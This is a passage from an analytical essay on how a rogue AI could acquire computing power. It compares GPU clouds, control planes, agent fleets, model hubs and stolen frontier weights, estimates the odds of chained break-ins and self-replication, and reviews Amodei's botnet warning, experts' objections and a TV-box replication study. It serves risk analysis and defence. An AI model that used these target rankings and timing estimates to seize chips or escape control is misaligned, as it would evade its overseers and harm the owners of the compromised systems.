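| Cloud control plane | Authority over many customers' machines (O) | At most, every machine in a region (E) | Unknown (U) | About 22 hours at Rackspace Spot (O) | Yes, except copied data (O) | A model to run (E) |
| GPU cloud | Chips to run agents on (E) | 10,000 chips in the earlier example (E) | 5% in that example (E) | Unknown (U) | Yes, if necessary by cutting the power (E) | A model to run (E) |
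| Agent fleet | The agents' permissions, sometimes their work (O) | Over 700 organisations through Drift (E) | Unknown (U) | 12 days for Drift's tokens (O) | Yes, except copied data (O) | Its own workers, unless it can direct the agents (E) |
| Model hub | Passwords and machines of people who load a bad file (E) | 244,000 counted downloads of one fake model, mostly inflated (E) | Unknown (U) | Under 18 hours on the hub, longer for copies (O) | The upload, but not the copies (O) | Users who have AI chips (E) |
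| Frontier weights | A copy of a top model (E) | Any suitable chips the thief can find (E) | All of the file, given enough chips (E) | Indefinite, but the lead lasts months (E) | No (O) | At least one server of AI chips (E) |
| SolarWinds | Secrets (O) | Fewer than 18,000 customers (E) | About 0.6% (E) | Almost nine months (O) | The access, but not the secrets (O) | Skilled spies (E) |
| NotPetya | Disruption (O) | M.E.Doc's users and connected networks (O) | Almost none, for growth (E) | Hours or days (E) | Yes, by rebuilding computers (O) | A way to profit from damage (E) |
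| Bangladesh Bank | Money (O) | Nearly $1 billion requested (O) | About 8% (O) | Days of access; the money, open-ended (E) | Mainly the payments that banks stopped (O) | Money launderers (O) |

In the first week, a GPU cloud would probably be most useful to a rogue AI that was short of chips, because 500 idle chips could run about 5,600 agents on long jobs. The control plane of one of the largest clouds might give it more chips, but those companies have had longer to secure their systems. A large agent fleet could supply even more workers, but they would run on a vendor's model under the vendor's monitoring, and an intruder with only the agents' permissions would get no workers. A model hub reaches many machines, but most are too small to run a capable model. Stolen weights rank last because the thief can't use them without chips to run them on.

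After a year the order is almost reversed. The owners have probably taken back the chips and cancelled the credentials. Some copies of a malicious model may still be in use, and the thief still has the weights. If the weights came from a stronger model, free models have probably caught up with it, but a copy of the rogue AI itself would still have the advantage of sharing its goals.

Nobody has observed the usable share for any of the five modern targets, which is the table's biggest weakness.

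### Money, secrets and workers

The three past cases yielded secrets, disruption and money, but people had to do more work before any of it brought them further power. Somebody had to read what the SolarWinds intruders copied, and the Bangladesh Bank thieves had to move their money through casinos. An intruder who took over chips that run a capable model would gain labor directly, and could use some of it for the next break-in the same day.

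Money converts into workers better than this contrast suggests, though. At $5 per chip per hour, the $81 million from Bangladesh Bank would rent

$81 million ÷ $5 ÷ 24 = 675,000 chip-days

or 450 times what 500 seized chips supply in three days. Even if launderers kept half, the rest would pay for more than 900 chips for a year.

The main advantage of seized chips is therefore that an intruder can use them quickly, without needing launderers or a provider's approval.

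The quality of the workers matters as well as their number. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had agents break into test machines and set up a working copy of a free Qwen model on each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, and a free model, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 33%. Opus did not have its own weights, so it copied Qwen's, and each copy was less capable than Opus.

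If those rates held at every step, with one attempt at each, a chain of three break-ins started by Opus and continued by copies of Qwen3.6-27B would succeed about 9% of the time (0.81 × 0.33 × 0.33). If Opus could copy its own weights instead, the chain would succeed about 53% of the time (0.81³). Repeated attempts would narrow the difference, and both models are now old.

### How far the old pattern holds

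In most past cases, many organisations relied on one system, the intruder used only a small part of the access it provided, and the owner could end that access after noticing the intrusion. Identity systems and agent fleets have followed this pattern so far. Storm-0558, for example, used its Microsoft key against only 22 organisations and lost its access when Microsoft invalidated the key.

The reason for the small share may be different for a rogue AI that wanted workers, which would be limited more by the number of idle chips than by caution. That number could rise suddenly, for example when a provider had just installed a large batch for a customer who had not yet started using it.

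Frontier weights don't fit the pattern, because other companies' machines don't take commands from the weights file and the owner can't take back a stolen copy. Stealing them is more like stealing an industrial design than like the SolarWinds compromise.

### Getting both chips and weights

A rogue AI that got chips without frontier weights could still run models that are free to download. Chips alone are therefore much more useful to it than weights alone, at least while free models stay only a few months behind the frontier.

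The prototype virus that Clark described, built by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, is designed to run free models on the machines it infects. Their paper, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), reports that copies started successfully in 93.8% of attempts when they did not have to set up their own model, and failed more often when they did. Better software would plausibly close much of this gap. How far a real virus of this kind spread would also depend on how common machines with GPUs were.

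An intruder that wanted both chips and frontier weights might need two break-ins. Suppose it has a 10% chance of stealing the weights and a 20% chance of seizing a GPU cloud. If the two are independent, its chance of getting both is

0.10 × 0.20 = 2%

If the first break-in also yields credentials that raise its chance at the cloud to 60%, the result is

0.10 × 0.60 = 6%

And if the weights and enough usable chips are in the same place, one break-in is enough and the chance is the full 10%.

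The two could well be in the same place. AI companies run their models on rented servers, so an intruder in the layer beneath those servers might reach both. An AI that took over part of its own developer's systems would already be close to both. Platformer quotes a forecast that such a foothold inside an AI company could plausibly "spiral all the way to a takeover".

The order of the break-ins matters too, because stolen weights usually stay useful for longer than an intruder can hold seized chips. Suppose each kind of break-in has a 5% chance of succeeding in any month. A thief who already has weights with a seven-month head start has a 1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 30% chance of finding chips before free models catch up. An intruder that seizes the chips first and holds them for three days has only about a 0.5% chance of getting the weights in time. These percentages are invented, but they suggest that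 a developer that discovers a theft of weights can still help by warning the companies that rent out chips.

### Amodei's botnet

A rogue AI might try to gain resources without compromising any single major target. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet". A botnet is a large group of hijacked devices controlled by one operator. He thinks a swarm as misaligned as the agents in July's Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He mentioned damage of hundreds of billions of dollars, at least 20 times the White House estimate for NotPetya.

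Amodei described what might become possible, and the period he named runs until September 2027. He gave few details of how it would happen, according to Sabin's *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (2026). Greg Notch, technology chief of the security company Expel, told Sabin that the idea was "far-fetched" and that anyone can invent such plots without showing how they would happen.

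Several critics object mainly to the words "entire internet". In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said that the internet consists of many networks, with millions of routers from different makers running different operating systems, and that "there is no central switch to flip". Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, called a complete takeover nearly impossible and very expensive, and thought it more useful to ask what "take over" would mean in practice.

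The variety of routers offers less protection where everyone uses the same software. Boston 25 News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, an Associated Press story, notes that one security company's faulty update in 2024 grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. Rahul Madduluri, a co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that agents would have to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. Those providers would then be jackpot targets. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, also doubts that AI will take over the whole internet, but told CBS News that a disaster would not have to be that large.

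Other critics doubt that a swarm could find enough computing power. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Sabin that ordinary botnets cost their operators little to run, while an AI swarm needs models and chips. He called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet", because companies can cut off a swarm that uses their commercial models, and a swarm that uses free models still needs somebody to supply the chips.

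Even a trillion-parameter model can fit on one server, so John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, overstated the obstacle when he told the Associated Press that today's smartest models need massive data centres just to run. His point that few places could host many copies is stronger. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, said an AI might get onto outside chips by paying for them or by using them without the owner's knowledge.

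### Ten million TV boxes

A month after Amodei's essay, two Anthropic researchers considered cheap devices, such as smart ovens and off-brand TV boxes, as a way around the shortage of chips. For *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) spread a 26-billion-parameter model over 15 TV boxes costing about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens per second, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026), so a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes.

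Criminals have already assembled botnets of the necessary size. Jacobs, in *The rise of mega botnets weaponizing hacked devices for internet-scale attacks*, describes one that Google dismantled in 2025, after it had grown from 74,000 Android TV devices to more than 10 million in about two years. In groups of 15, ten million boxes at the speed of Anthropic's test would produce

10,000,000 ÷ 15 × 0.39 = 260,000 tokens per second

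At the speed DeepSeek reported, the servers holding 500 seized chips would produce about 530,000, twice as many as the boxes, with a far better model. This comparison may somewhat understate what the boxes could do. Each box holds only two of the model's layers and sits idle while the others run, so a group that handled 15 tasks at once might do up to 15 times as much. Ten million boxes would then match about 3,600 AI chips, still only about a third of the chips in the example cloud.

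The botnet's advantage would be that an AI could hold it for longer, because it has no central point to switch off. Zhou and Freeman expect it to grow slowly, doubling over days. In their test on eight simulated devices, GLM-5.2 spread to all eight in four of five trials. But the devices had no password protection, so the researchers treat the result as an upper bound, and GLM-5.2 is much too large to run on such devices. The small models that fit still make mistakes when they try to combine all the steps. If they keep improving at their usual rate, they will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. Saxton's *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (2026) quotes the researchers' caveat that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

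Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* reports that Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the study interesting but saw more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration" in it. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Engadget he wouldn't have started to worry seriously until about the summer of 2027. The difference is a matter of months, and that date falls within Amodei's period.

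Defenders have removed infections of this kind before. During the Mirai botnet of 2016, internet providers cut infected customers off from most websites and cleared 92% of infections in 14 days, compared with 74% among customers who received no notice, La Nouvelle Tribune reports. In a botnet of ten million devices, these rates would leave 800,000 infected instead of 2.6 million. But devices that are still insecure can be infected again. After US authorities broke up another botnet in 2025, a rival group quickly took over more than a quarter of its roughly 95,000 machines, according to Jacobs.

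Michael Bailey, who studies botnets at Georgia Tech, doubts that a real botnet would put a model on every device. He suggests in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that most devices would get only a small program that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network. This would largely answer Lee's objection about cost, since a few thousand agents on good chips could direct millions of cheap devices. But defenders could then find those chips and switch them off. The agents would also have to obtain the chips, and Zhou and Freeman call the GPUs in data centres a clear, high-value target.
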